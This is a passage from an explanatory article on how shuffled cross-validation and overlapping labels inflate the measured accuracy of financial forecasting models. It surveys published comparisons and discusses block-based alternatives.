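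A test on later data can also miss a real signal. Nikolopoulos, who describes the audit as "a stress test, not a certification", simulated returns that carried over part of the previous day's move, but only after large moves. When a quarter of the move carried over after moves of more than one standard deviation, the test detected the effect in every simulation. When only 5% carried over, after moves of more than three standard deviations, the detection rate was 4.8%, no better than chance.

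### Shuffled and walk-forward results compared

In one experiment, which he calls a temporal integrity audit, Nikolopoulos compares a shuffled split with a walk-forward test. For a strategy with no skill, the absolute value of the t-statistic should average about 0.80 and exceed 1.96 in 5% of simulations.

| Test | Average size of t-statistic | Share above 1.96 |
|---|---|---|
| No skill, in theory | 0.80 | 5% |
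| Walk-forward | 0.91 | 9.2% |
| Shuffled | 1.64 | 36.4% |

Shuffling made a significant result about four times as likely. The walk-forward test also gave too many significant results, and Nikolopoulos warns elsewhere that his significance tests do this in short samples.

He attributes the inflation to the standard error, which was about 28% too small under shuffling. Unlike copying a neighbour's label, this makes the strategy's returns look more certain without necessarily making them look better. The cause may be that shuffling hides the dependence between successive returns. If a strategy's good days tend to come together, 1,000 days of results contain less information than 1,000 independent days would. Standard errors for time series allow for this by measuring how each return relates to the ones just before it, and shuffling destroys that relationship.

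Suppose the correlation between returns k days apart is ρᵏ. Ignoring the dependence then shrinks the standard error, in a long sample, to a fraction

√((1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ))

of its correct value. This equals 0.72 when ρ is about 0.32, so moderate dependence would be enough to explain the 28%.

However, a standard error that is 28% too small would only raise the average t-statistic from 0.91 to about 1.26, so something else must have contributed to the 1.64. Nikolopoulos does not say which model or simulated market produced these figures, so it is hard to tell whether the rest of the increase comes from leaked outcomes or some other feature of the design. The experiment is good evidence that shuffling can create significance, but weaker evidence about how it does so.

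### Searching over many strategies

Noise can also look useful without any leak, as the best of 100 useless strategies did in the earlier example. When K independent strategies have no skill, the probability that at least one passes a 5% significance test is

1 − 0.95ᴷ.

This gives 23% for five strategies, 40% for ten and 92% for fifty. Nikolopoulos's white-noise simulations are close to these figures:

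| Strategies tried | Best one looks significant | Average t-statistic when chosen | Average t-statistic on later data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 22.3% | 1.58 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 40.2% | 1.90 | 0.81 |
| 50 | 92.3% | 2.52 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 100.0% | 3.48 | 0.80 |

(The t-statistics are averages of their size, ignoring the sign.)

The figures in the last column hardly change, because luck on the selection data does not carry over to new data. A researcher can therefore correct for the search by testing the selected strategy once on later data. This fails if the later data also becomes part of the search, for example if the researcher keeps changing the strategy until it passes.

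The search and the random split are separate problems. The fake VIX was a single input, not the best of a thousand, and it improved the score because of the random split.

It is tempting to assume that a search does little harm if all the candidates are similar. Nikolopoulos measured the effective number of independent candidates as

K_eff = K² / (sum of all squared correlations between candidates),

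where the sum runs over every entry of the correlation matrix. It equals K if the candidates are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. He tried 400 settings of boosted trees, a model that adds many small decision trees together, and found an effective number of only 2.9. Three independent attempts would produce a significant winner about 14% of the time. The actual rate was 88.2% on the selection data, falling to 4.7% on later data.

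The effective number understated the problem because flexible models can fit random quirks in the selection data even when their predictions are similar. A penalised linear regression did better, but 400 settings with an effective number of 1.7 still produced a significant winner 35.8% of the time.

### A real series with almost no inflation

Nikolopoulos also compared random and time-ordered validation on real data, using the daily volatility of SPY. Volatility is persistent, so this seems a likely place for a random split to inflate the score. The model was a lasso, a linear regression that shrinks its coefficients and sets some to zero. Its inputs were past volatility over a day, a week and a month, along with the previous 20 daily returns.

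Random cross-validation gave an R² of 0.212, and a walk-forward test that refitted the model every five days gave 0.211. A simpler regression using only the three volatility measures reached 0.238 on the walk-forward data. Nikolopoulos concludes that researchers should measure the inflation in each case instead of assuming it.

A lasso with 23 inputs has little ability to memorise individual days, which may be why the gap is so small. The comparison is also imperfect because the two R² values come from different data. The typical error was 0.000446 under random cross-validation and 0.000594 in the walk-forward test, so for R² to be nearly equal, the variance of the outcome must have been about 77% higher in the walk-forward data. If one set was harder to predict than the other, that could have hidden some inflation.

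## How large is the inflation on financial data and in published studies?

Researchers measure the inflation on real data by scoring the same model on the same dataset twice, once with a random split and once with a chronological split. The gap between the scores ranges from almost nothing to most of the apparent performance. Published studies that used only a random split have no second score, so readers have to judge the inflation from the test's design and attempts to reproduce the result.

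### Paired comparisons

*The Illusion of Alpha* (2026) reports one of the largest gaps. It tests classifiers that choose shares for a long-short portfolio, which buys the shares the model ranks highest and sells short those it ranks lowest. Random K-fold raised the annualised Sharpe ratio of XGBoost, a version of boosted trees, from 0.17 to 1.75. At an annual volatility of 10%, that raises the excess return from 1.7% to 17.5% a year.

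The study uses 30 simulated shares over ten years and 49 real industry portfolios of American shares. The abstract doesn't identify the dataset behind its Sharpe ratios, so they may describe the simulated shares. Over ten years, a Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1/√10, or 0.32, so a rise of 1.58 is too large to attribute to chance. The clean score is less certain. In a separate experiment on leaky retraining, the leak raised XGBoost's ratio from a clean 0.57 to 1.76.

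The market's overall move probably explains little of the gap, because it affects both sides of a long-short portfolio and largely cancels out. A model could still learn from neighbouring rows which kinds of shares did well at the time. Another leak in the study was worse than random K-fold. Scaling the features with a rolling window that reached 16 days into the future gave Sharpe ratios of 1.15 to 2.84 across the models, compared with 0.15 to 0.57 for clean scaling.

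The table compares this result with pairs from Xue and colleagues, Cerqua and colleagues, and Nikolopoulos. The county data cover incomes rather than markets, but they form a panel with a strong shared shock.

| Task and label horizon | Model | Metric | Random split | Time-ordered test | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-short share portfolio | XGBoost | Sharpe ratio | 1.75 | 0.17 | *The Illusion of Alpha* |
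| Direction of share prices after news | Random forest, MiniLM headlines | Matthews correlation | 0.178 | 0.033 | Xue and colleagues |
| Direction of share prices after news | Logistic regression, MiniLM headlines | Matthews correlation | 0.059 | 0.037 | Xue and colleagues |
| Fall in county income, one year ahead | Random forest | AUC | 0.757 | 0.699 | Cerqua and colleagues |
| Same, with 2009 as the time-ordered test | Random forest | AUC | 0.792 | 0.440 | Cerqua and colleagues |
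| Volatility of SPY, one day ahead | Lasso | R² | 0.212 | 0.211 | Nikolopoulos |

These pairs are not a representative sample, because most come from researchers who were studying leakage and had reason to choose settings where it might appear.

The two tests in a pair also tend to cover different dates, which matters most in the 2009 comparison. Both county rows use only predictors from earlier years, so they avoid the same-year information that affected the averages for leaky and clean models. However, the 2009 experiment has 21,406 rows, covering 3,058 counties over seven years. In the version with the larger test sets, the random split tests the model on 4,710 rows, more than one year contains. It therefore seems to draw its test rows from all seven years, while the time-ordered test covers only the recession year. Part of the 0.352 gap must reflect how hard 2009 was to predict.

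Over the full period, the size of the gap depends on the test design. Cerqua and colleagues ran each comparison with a smaller and a larger test set, and with and without each county's past income among the predictors. Across random forests and XGBoost, there are eight pairs with lagged predictors and almost equal training sets. The random split's AUC ranges from 0.058 above the time-ordered split's to 0.021 below it, and is lower in two of the eight pairs. The first county row in the table shows the largest of these gaps.

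Training sets of unequal size can also distort a comparison. Xue and colleagues further trained FinBERT, a language model adapted to financial text, to predict share prices. Its random-split score was 2.72 times its chronological score when the training sets differed in size, and 1.75 times when the sizes matched. The ratio was 1.1 when they left FinBERT unchanged and fitted a logistic regression to its output. This simpler design also had the highest chronological score in their audit, at 0.060.

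One random forest in the same audit had a ratio of 28.9, but its chronological score was 0.001, so the random split added only about 0.03. The random split added much more, 0.145, to the score of the forest in the table, which has a ratio of 5.4.

### A small average effect across 129 datasets

A broader comparison found much less inflation. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, searched 1,853 public datasets and found 129 with column names referring to time. Of these, 92 hold exchange rates and 14 have genuine timestamps from other fields, including card fraud and the electricity market. The other 23 have columns that aren't timestamps, such as weekly working hours.

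Comparing five-fold cross-validation directly with a walk-forward test would be unfair, because cross-validation usually trains on more data. It trains on 80% of the rows in each fold. A walk-forward test that divides the data into six equal blocks and tests on the last five trains on one block at first and five at the end, or half the data on average. A model trained on less data usually scores lower even if nothing leaks.

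Roth therefore added a size-matched control, which shuffles the rows and then uses the same fold sizes as the walk-forward test. Each model in the control trains on the same number of rows as the corresponding walk-forward model, so the difference between the two tests measures the effect of time order without the effect of training size.

| Datasets | Number | Average AUC gain from shuffling |
|---|---|---|
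| Exchange rates | 92 | −0.006 |
| Other datasets with genuine timestamps | 14 | +0.023 |
| Datasets with misleading time columns | 23 | +0.002 |

The average gain of 0.023 is a rough estimate. Shuffling raised the score in only eight of the 14 datasets, and a fair coin would land heads at least eight times in 14 tosses about 40% of the time. The average may also depend heavily on the card fraud data, where shuffling added 0.12 to the AUC in a sample of 20,000 transactions but only 0.013 in the full set of 284,000. If the average includes the first figure, replacing it with the second would lower the average to about 0.015. Fraud is rare, so a small sample may contain too few cases to measure AUC reliably. On the electricity data, shuffling raised the score by 0.03.

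Roth uses the exchange rates as a control, reasoning that prices in an efficient market have no pattern over time for a model to exploit. The structure of the data also helps explain the result. Roth tested each currency pair as a separate dataset, so market shocks shared across assets could not leak the outcome. If each label covers a single period, overlapping labels could not leak it either.

The result might not hold for a model with 20-day labels or one trained on all 92 currency pairs together. Roth warns that 0.023 is not an upper bound, because labels measured over rolling windows, or features built with future data, could cause much more inflation than this experiment could detect.

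A small gain in accuracy can also have a large effect on a Sharpe ratio. Suppose a strategy takes ten independent positions of equal size every day, returns are normally distributed, and the model's accuracy p is the same for large and small moves. The annualised Sharpe ratio is then about

(2p − 1) × √(2/π) × √(10 × 252).

Raising accuracy from 50.2% to 52.2% raises the Sharpe ratio from 0.16 to 1.76, a gap like the one in *The Illusion of Alpha*. In practice, the gain in accuracy would have to be larger to produce that gap, because real positions are rarely independent. Inflation that looks negligible in AUC could still account for a strategy's entire profit.

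### The case of 95% accuracy

Khaidem, Saha and Dey (2016), in *Predicting the direction of stock market prices using random forest*, reported accuracies of about 85% to 95% for price movements one to three months ahead. They began by smoothing each share's price history, using the formula

Sₜ = αYₜ + (1 − α)Sₜ₋₁,

where Y is the original series, S is the smoothed one and α is between 0 and 1. From the smoothed data they calculated six technical indicators, such as the relative strength index, which compares average gains with average losses over the past 14 days. The label for day i was

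sign(closeᵢ₊d − closeᵢ),

where d was 30, 60 or 90 days. With one row per day, two adjacent 90-day labels have 89 of their 90 daily price changes in common.

The error estimate came from out-of-bag testing, a method specific to models such as random forests. Each tree trains on a bootstrap sample, usually made by drawing rows at random with replacement until the sample is as large as the original dataset. This leaves about 37% of the rows out of each tree's sample. Out-of-bag testing scores each row using only the trees that did not train on it.

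This amounts to a different random split for every tree. If a tree did not train on a given day, there is still an 86% chance that it trained on at least one of the two adjacent days. The method works well when rows are independent, but here it has the same fault as shuffled cross-validation.

Khaidem and colleagues also reported accuracy on test samples but didn't explain how they chose those samples. For Apple, the test accuracies are within a percentage point of the out-of-bag accuracies, which suggests that the test samples also came from a random split. The table compares their results with the accuracy that copying the adjacent day's label would achieve if returns were unpredictable.

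| Label horizon | Copying an adjacent label | Apple, out-of-bag | Apple, test | Samsung, test | General Electric, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 91.8% | 87.6% | 88.3% | 86.8% | 84.7% |
| 60 days | 94.2% | 92.9% | 93.1% | 90.6% | 90.8% |
| 90 days | 95.3% | 94.4% | 94.5% | 94.0% | 92.5% |

Every reported accuracy is slightly below the figure for copying, and accuracy increases with the horizon. The upward trend in Apple's share price does not explain these results. The paper's figures for correctly predicted rises and falls imply that the price rose in about 58% of the test cases at each horizon, so always predicting a rise would have been right only that often. The model also correctly predicted more than 92% of the falls at 90 days.

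The resemblance is strong evidence of leakage, but measuring the leakage would require a rerun with a chronological split. A programmer who tried to reproduce the paper got much worse results, published the code, and also suspected leakage.

In an earlier study of 3M shares, which Khaidem and colleagues use as a benchmark, accuracy also rose with the horizon, from between 44.5% and 58.2% for the next day, when labels do not overlap, to 79.3% at 44 days. On the same data, Khaidem and colleagues reported 96.9% at 88 days. A share with an upward trend is also more likely to end higher over a longer horizon, so the benchmark's improvement need not come from leakage.

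Khaidem and colleagues credit the smoothing for part of their advantage over earlier work. It is a legitimate step in building the features because it uses only past prices. But it also makes the indicators change more slowly, which would make it easier for a model to infer dates from them under a random split.

The smoothing would cause a different problem if the closing prices in the labels were smoothed too, and Khaidem and colleagues do not specify whether they were. A smoothed price lags behind the actual price, so part of its next move is already known. If the actual price is a random walk and α is 0.2, the gap between today's actual and smoothed prices correctly predicts the direction of the smoothed price over the next three days 75% of the time. A trader could not profit from this, because nobody can buy or sell at the smoothed price.

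This might explain their results at short horizons. For Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, they reported 85% to 87% accuracy at three days. In an unpredictable market, copying one adjacent three-day label would give only 73%. Even a model that could average the two neighbours' three-day price changes, which the labels don't contain, would reach only 80%. Overlap alone therefore doesn't seem enough to produce these results. If smoothed labels contributed, a chronological split would remove only part of the inflation.

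### How common is the problem?

Nobody has a reliable estimate of the share of financial studies with inflated results. The best-known count, an audit by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that Roth cites, covers science more widely. It found 294 papers affected by leakage across 17 fields in 2023, and by mid-2024 their continuing survey listed 648 papers in 30 fields. These totals include every kind of leakage, such as preparing the training and test data together, not just random splits of time-ordered data. They can't be turned into a rate because they leave out the number of sound papers in the same fields.

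Cerqua and colleagues cite nine studies that apply machine learning to panel data on subjects such as tax audits, local bankruptcies and financial crises. None mentions data leakage by name, and only one, on predicting financial crises, explains in detail how its method guards against inflated scores. A paper can avoid leakage without using the term, and nine examples are too few to represent a field. Still, readers of the other eight would have trouble checking whether the reported scores measure forecasting accuracy.

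Look-ahead bias has also entered papers in leading finance journals in other ways. Nikolopoulos describes a 2023 article in the *Review of Financial Studies* that reported gains from machine-learning forecasts of company earnings. He cites a 2025 reassessment in the same journal as evidence that such gains often disappear when the analysis uses only information available at each decision date. Cerqua and colleagues cite a 2024 replication study of return forecasts as evidence that leakage of future information can have severe consequences even without machine learning.

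Other researchers recognized the problem early and avoided it. *C2P2* (2019), a paper on predicting whether cryptocurrency prices will rise or fall the next day, rejects random K-fold because it can use later days to predict earlier ones. The researchers used six months of Reddit data on 21 cryptocurrencies. They trained on the first four months, then moved the training window forward one day at a time through the remaining two. The test period is short, but every prediction in it relies only on earlier data.

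### What predicts a large gap?

Labels that cover long, overlapping periods are the clearest warning sign of inflated accuracy. Khaidem and colleagues reported accuracies that rise with the prediction horizon, much as they would if the model were copying labels from nearby training days. The inflation comes from training days close to the test day, as in Li's pure-noise experiment.

Wide panels are risky because they contain many outcomes from the same date, but narrower panels are risky too. Suppose again that the market's move accounts for a quarter of the variance of each share's return. With 30 shares and an 80/20 random split, the training set contains about 24 shares for each date. The best prediction from their average return has an R² of 0.22, compared with 0.25 for the 351 training shares in the larger American panel. Knowing the market's move helps most in forecasting whether each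 share will rise or fall. It matters less for a long-short portfolio, which depends on differences between groups of shares.

Persistent features help a model match a test row with its neighbours in time, or with other rows for the same asset. The county data can be used to test this, because Cerqua and colleagues ran their models with and without each county's past income. Adding past income raised the AUC under the random split by 0.012 to 0.046, depending on the model and the size of the test set. Under the time-ordered split, the AUC changed by no more than 0.003. A researcher using the random split would have concluded that past income was a valuable predictor of a fall in income, although it added almost nothing to the forecasts.

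Flexible models can make more use of these matches. Roth tested this on ordinary tabular data by putting copies of test rows into the training set. Copying inflated a decision tree's AUC by 0.011 more than a logistic regression's when the duplication rate was 5%, and by 0.064 more when it was 30%. Adjacent rows in a financial dataset are rarely exact copies, but overlapping windows and labels can make them nearly identical. The two models trained on news headlines show the same contrast.

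These conditions matter most in combination. SPY's volatility is persistent, but the lasso was too simple to gain much from that. In the exchange-rate data, neighbouring rows probably contained little useful information to memorise. With 60-day labels and slow-moving indicators, neighbouring rows do contain such information, and a flexible model can memorise it. A high score under a random split is then almost no evidence that the model can forecast.

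## When is random cross-validation acceptable for time series?

Shuffled K-fold cross-validation can give a fair estimate of forecasting error for purely autoregressive models, which predict a series only from its own past values. Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018) show in *A note on the validity of cross-validation* that this holds as long as the models' errors are uncorrelated over time. Few financial models meet both conditions.

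### Why it can work for an autoregression

Suppose a model predicts today's value from the last p values, which we collect in xₜ:

yₜ = f(xₜ) + εₜ.

Suppose yₜ = f(xₜ) + εₜ, where f(xₜ) is the best possible prediction from the inputs xₜ and εₜ is the remaining error. A random split might put day 50 in the test set and day 51 in training, so the training row for day 51 has the test label y₅₀ among its inputs. Memorising that row does not help the model predict day 50 if ε₅₁ and ε₅₀ are uncorrelated, because the model learns from the row's label, and the unpredictable part of that label is ε₅₁.

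Let f̂ be the model fitted without day t. Its expected squared error on that day is

E[(yₜ − f̂(xₜ))²] = σ² + E[(f(xₜ) − f̂(xₜ))²] − 2E[εₜ f̂(xₜ)].

The first term is noise that no model can remove, and the second is the error in estimating f. For a day after the end of the data, these would be the only two terms. The third term is the leak, which is nonzero if the fitted model contains information about the test day's own error.

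The result holds only if the series is stationary, meaning its statistical behaviour stays the same over time, and the model has enough lags. A model with five lags is adequate for a series that depends on its last three values, because the other two coefficients can be zero. A model with one lag would miss some of that dependence, so its errors on neighbouring days would be correlated. Bergmeir and colleagues argue that machine-learning models often have more lags than they need, in which case cross-validation can still guard against overfitting.

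A simulation study compared cross-validation with a single holdout at the end of the series. It used three kinds of stationary series, with 1,000 series of 200 values for each. In the first kind, each value depended on the previous three values. In the second, it depended on the previous random shock. The third had a yearly cycle fitted to monthly accidental deaths in the United States. Cross-validation estimated the true error more accurately than the holdout, provided that the model was correctly specified.

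Cross-validation's advantage comes partly from testing on more of the data. With 200 observations, ten-fold cross-validation tests the model on all 200, while a holdout of the last 30% tests it on 60. If the squared errors are independent and equally variable, their average has a standard error about 1.8 times as large with the holdout. This matters most in macroeconomics, where a series may have only a few hundred monthly values.

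Random cross-validation is also hard to use with many traditional forecasting techniques, which work through a series in order and cannot easily handle the gaps that random folds leave, according to the survey *Forecasting* (2020). Regressions and tree models avoid this problem because each row of their data already contains the lags they need.

### The bias that remains

Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, objects that the third term is generally not zero, even if the model is correct. His counterexample is a series in which each value yₜ is ρ times the previous value plus an error εₜ. Leaving out row t removes yₜ as a label, but yₜ is still the input in row t+1, and εₜ affects every later value. The coefficient fitted to the remaining rows therefore depends on εₜ. The term is exactly zero for the last day of the sample, because every training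 row is earlier than that day.

Lusompa shows that the bias can remain even if the errors form a martingale difference sequence, which means that the expected error is always zero given the past errors. Such errors can be uncorrelated and still dependent. Many researchers had assumed that this condition removes the bias, and Lusompa lists a 2022 study of machine learning in macroeconomic forecasting, by Goulet Coulombe and colleagues, as an example. The bias would disappear if the inputs were also unrelated to the errors at every other date, but a model that uses lagged values cannot satisfy this, since today's error becomes part of tomorrow's input.

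Lusompa does not estimate the size of the bias, but notes that it vanishes as the sample grows. In his counterexample it is probably small. The fitted coefficient equals ρ plus the ratio

Σ yⱼ₋₁εⱼ / Σ y²ⱼ₋₁,

where both sums leave out row t. If the denominator were a constant, the third term would be exactly zero, because whichever of εₜ and εⱼ comes later has an expected value of zero given everything before it. The bias can only come from the denominator's dependence on εₜ. In a series with a short memory, doubling the sample should therefore cut the bias to about a quarter or less, while the estimation error only halves. With 1,000 observations the bias would hardly matter, but with 50 it could change the choice between two similar models.

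This reasoning fails if the model is wrong in a way that leaves its errors correlated. The bias can then be as large as the estimation error, or much larger.

### What happens when the series changes

*Evaluating time series forecasting models* (Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič, 2020) compared 11 ways of estimating forecast error on 174 real series from finance, energy, meteorology and other fields. A statistical test classified 97 of the series as stationary and 77 as non-stationary. The researchers estimated each model's error from the first 70% of a series, then compared the estimate with the model's actual error on the last 30%.

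Blocked cross-validation, which divides the data into unbroken periods instead of shuffling it, worked best on the stationary series. Repeated holdout worked best on the non-stationary series. It picks several dates at random, then trains on the data before each date and tests on the data just after it. Shuffled cross-validation did poorly on both groups and tended to underestimate the error.

Cross-validation's poor performance on stationary series is surprising, since all the models were autoregressive. The models may have missed some of the structure in the series, leaving correlated errors. Cerqueira and colleagues also argue that earlier comparisons favoured cross-validation by comparing its many test folds with a single holdout. When they repeated the simulations of Bergmeir and colleagues, cross-validation again beat the single holdout. But on the series that depended on its last three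 values, repeated holdout beat shuffled cross-validation, and walk-forward tests in blocks did best.

Their results also weaken the case for shuffling short samples. On 90 of the real series, they started with 100 observations available for estimation and added 100 at a time, and the ranking of the methods stayed much the same.

Real series differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which kind of change causes the problem. Schnaubelt (2019), in *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes*, simulated autoregressive series of 10,000 values and changed one property at a time. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error, in percentage points, of each method's R² estimate for a linear regression. The growing window is a walk-forward test that trains on all earlier data.

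| What changes over time | Random cross-validation | Blocked cross-validation | Growing window | Last 10% as test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Mean drifts at random | 15.2 | 9.9 | 9.7 | 9.9 |
| Coefficients shrink steadily | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Coefficients rise and fall in a cycle | 5.3 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Volatility jumps | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 3.6 |

Random cross-validation has a slight advantage when the process generating the data is stable, and it works well with cycles and jumps in volatility. It does worst when the mean drifts or the coefficients shrink. With a drifting mean, it overstated R² by an average of 9.6 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for the growing window.

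Schnaubelt explains the pattern as a trade-off. Cross-validation trains on more data, which reduces the estimation error, but a forward test better matches the time gap between the final model's training data and the data it will be used on. If the relationship keeps moving in one direction, matching that gap matters more than having extra data. If it moves in a cycle, later data may resemble earlier data, so the larger training set is more useful.

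Schnaubelt also tested the methods on S&P 500 shares from 1990 to 2015. Each of the 1,000 repetitions used 250 shares over 1,000 days. The models predicted whether a share would beat the day's median return, using its own returns over the past 1 to 240 days. Random cross-validation gave the least accurate estimates and forward tests the most accurate. The difference was about 10% of the estimated error. The design avoided two common sources of leakage, because one-day labels do not overlap and subtracting the median removes most of the market's shared movement.

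### Block methods and how much data they remove

Statisticians have developed versions of cross-validation that keep later data in training but remove the rows closest to the test data. Burman, Chow and Nolan introduced h-block cross-validation in 1994. It tests on one observation at a time and leaves out the h observations on either side as well, so it removes 2h + 1 observations and trains on

N − 2h − 1.

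The gap should be long enough for observations on opposite sides of it to be nearly independent. Racine showed in 2000 that h-block cross-validation can fail to settle on the right model even with unlimited data. His alternative, hv-block cross-validation, tests on a block of 2v + 1 observations with a gap of h on either side. It trains on

N − 2h − 2v − 1

observations and moves the block forward one step at a time, giving N − 2v folds.

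Suppose each daily row has a 20-day label. Labels up to 19 days apart share returns, so h should be at least 19.

| Method | Test rows per fold | Rows removed as a gap | Training rows | Folds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0 | 999 | 1,000 |
| h-block, h = 19 | 1 | 38 | 961 | 1,000 |
| hv-block, h = 19, v = 50 | 101 | 38 | 861 | 900 |

(These figures apply away from the ends of the sample, where part of the gap would fall outside the data.)

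Fitting a model 900 times is slow, so researchers often use K separate blocks with a gap around each. Purged cross-validation adapts this method to financial labels.

A gap works badly with shuffled folds. In ten-fold cross-validation, each fold has 100 test rows scattered through the 1,000-row sample, and nearly all the remaining rows are within 19 days of a test row. Removing them would leave only about 15 rows for training. A gap of this length is practical only if the test rows form blocks.

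In Schnaubelt's simulations, using blocks reduced the error much more than adding gaps around them. With a drifting mean, moving from random to blocked cross-validation reduced the typical error from 15.2 to 9.9 points. Adding a gap of five observations on either side of each test block reduced it by less than 0.1 points, because most observations in a long block are already far from its edges. A wider gap might help with overlapping labels but not with regime changes.

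### Financial tasks that break the conditions

Multi-day labels violate the condition of uncorrelated errors because they overlap. With 20-day labels in an unpredictable market, the errors on adjacent days have a correlation of 0.95 even for the best possible model.

Hansen (2010), in *Multi-Step Forecast Model Selection*, works out what this does to a linear regression. A model's error on its own training data is smaller than its forecast error, and a good selection method has to correct for the difference. In a regression with n observations and k coefficients, leave-one-out cross-validation in effect adds 2kσ²/n to the training error. For a horizon of h days, the right correction is 2Bσ²/n. In a simple case where the features are unrelated to the errors,

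B = k × [1 + 2 Σ ρʲ(1 − j/h)],

where the sum runs from j = 1 to h − 1 and ρ is each feature's correlation with its own value the day before. If the features do not persist, B equals k and leave-one-out is fine. As ρ approaches 1, B approaches kh, so with 20-day labels the correction is too small by a factor of up to 20.

With 1,000 days of 20-day labels and four useless features with ρ = 0.95, B is about 58 instead of 4. Leave-one-out would give an R² of about 0.05, so even this small regression would appear to forecast an unpredictable market. The R² on new data would be about −0.06.

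To solve this, Hansen leaves every row within h − 1 days of the test row out of the training data. This is h-block cross-validation, with a gap of 19 days for 20-day labels. He shows that it gives an approximately unbiased estimate of the forecast error. He also used it on simulated series of 50 observations to set the weights for combining a fitted regression with a forecast of zero. The combined forecast had the lowest error in nearly every case, and its advantage was largest for persistent series at horizons of 8 and 12 periods.

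In a panel, the errors of different shares on the same date are correlated, so test folds should hold out whole dates to keep every share's return on a test day out of training. A researcher also has to measure the gap between training and test data in dates rather than rows, because removing 39 rows from the earlier panel of 439 American shares would cover less than a tenth of one day.

Technical indicators are harder to judge. A moving average is computed from a share's own past prices, like the inputs to an autoregression, but a few averages may omit lags that the forecast needs, which would leave correlated errors. The result does not cover trading volume, interest rates or news, because *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) restricts it to autoregressions without external variables. Slow-moving indicators also let a model identify roughly when an observation occurred, which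 matters if the errors are correlated or the market changes.

The tasks that come closest to meeting the conditions have a single asset, a one-period label, a model that uses only the asset's own past, and a period of stable behaviour. Nikolopoulos forecast SPY volatility from its past volatility and returns, and got almost the same R² under random and time-ordered validation. Shuffling did not raise the average score on Roth's exchange-rate datasets, which may have been similar.

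Software can check one of the conditions. *k-fold Cross-Validation applied to an autoregressive model*, by Caceres and Hyndman, documents a function in the R forecasting package that runs K-fold cross-validation and applies a Ljung-Box test to the model's residuals. The test looks for correlation between residuals at several lags, 24 by default. If it finds any, the cross-validated errors may be too low, and the documentation advises against using them. The test would readily detect the correlation caused by overlapping 20-day labels. Finding no correlation is weaker evidence, because the test examines one series at a time and so cannot detect correlation between shares. It is also not designed to detect a change of regime.

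### Choosing a model and reporting its performance

A biased score can still be useful for choosing between models. If random cross-validation understated every model's error by the same amount, the ranking would stay correct. Schnaubelt therefore treats low bias as most important for reporting how well a model will perform, and low variance as most important for choosing one.

With market data, the bias from shuffling is seldom the same for every model. Suppose a linear model has a true error of 1.00 and a random forest 1.03. If shuffling lowers the estimated errors to 0.98 and 0.90, the researcher chooses the random forest, which is the worse model. Shuffling commonly favors flexible models because they gain more from leaks. Lusompa notes that the bias also varies between candidate autoregressions, though it is much smaller there.

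Random cross-validation does not always have lower variance than a growing window. In Schnaubelt's simulations with shrinking coefficients, the variance of its estimation error was about 40% higher. The argument for using random cross-validation to choose a model is strongest when the series is short and stable and the candidate models are similar, such as autoregressions with different penalties on their coefficients.

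How a researcher combines the test scores can also affect the choice. *Cross-validatory model selection for Bayesian autoregressions with exogenous regressors* (2025) compares two ways of scoring probability forecasts for held-out observations, jointly and one at a time. When the data are serially dependent, joint scoring has a lower variance and picks the right model more often.

Reporting performance requires a stricter test than selecting a model, because an investor may use the reported figure to decide how much money to risk. A researcher who selects a model by random cross-validation should therefore calculate the reported accuracy and Sharpe ratio on later data that was not used to select it.

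### Tasks where filling gaps is the real job

Correlation between training and test data is acceptable if the training data will be correlated in the same way with the data the model predicts in use. *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data* (Rabinowicz and Rosset, 2019) gives a criterion for when ordinary cross-validation suits correlated data, and a corrected version for when it doesn't, which gives an unbiased estimate of prediction error in many of those cases. For most practical purposes, it is enough that the held-out cases resemble the cases that are actually missing and have the same kinds of known data around them.

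Random cross-validation can be acceptable when the task is to fill in missing prices. For example, a data supplier may have lost some days of a share's history, and a risk manager wants to reconstruct them from the prices before and after. Holding out random days is reasonable if the real gaps are isolated days. If the gaps last a week, the risk manager should hold out whole weeks.

The difference can be large. Suppose the logarithm of the price is a random walk with daily variance s², and we fill a gap of m days by drawing a straight line between the known prices at each end. The error variance on day i of the gap is

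s² × i(m + 1 − i)/(m + 1).

The error variance of filling in a single missing day is 0.5s², where s is the daily volatility. Over a gap of five days, it averages about 1.17s². If daily volatility is 1%, the typical error is 0.71% for a single day and 1.08% for the five-day gap, so a test on isolated days would understate the error in filling the gap by about a third. Forecasting one day ahead has an error variance of s², twice that of filling in a single day.

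A backtest must not treat a filled-in price as if it had been known on the day. The estimate for a missing Tuesday price depends on Wednesday's price, so a strategy that trades on it on Tuesday has look-ahead bias. The safe choice is to carry Monday's price forward or treat Tuesday's as missing.

Completing an option surface is another interpolation task. The surface gives the volatility implied by option prices for each strike price and expiry date. On any day only some of these options trade, and a bank may need to value the others. The quotes available at the time of valuation are legitimate inputs, even though they share the day's market movement with the missing ones. Same-day options leaked the answer in Wang and Ruf's hedging experiment because the label was a price change over the following day, whereas here the label is a price at the same moment as the inputs.

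To test a model that fills in missing option quotes, the researcher can hide some of the day's quotes and predict them from the rest. The hidden quotes should follow the pattern of real gaps. If the missing options are mostly those with strikes far from the current share price, hiding quotes at random would make the test too easy, because most of the hidden ones would have close neighbours on every side. If whole expiry dates are sometimes missing, the test should hide whole expiry dates too. A call and a put with the same strike and expiry should go into the same set, since for standard European options the price of one almost determines the price of the other.

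Some models learn the typical shape of the surface from past days and use it to complete today's. Testing them requires a chronological split between days and a random or patterned split within each test day, so that the model trains on surfaces from earlier days, receives part of a later day's surface, and predicts the rest. Shuffling the days would let the model learn shapes from a future crisis that a bank could not have seen at the time.

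## How should a chronological test be built?

Anyone building a chronological test has to decide how often to refit the model and how much history to train it on. A single holdout fits the model once, while walk-forward tests with expanding or rolling windows refit it as time passes.

### Three schedules

A single holdout is the simplest schedule. The researcher sorts the rows by date, picks two cutoff dates to separate the training, validation and test data, and fits, chooses and scores the model once.

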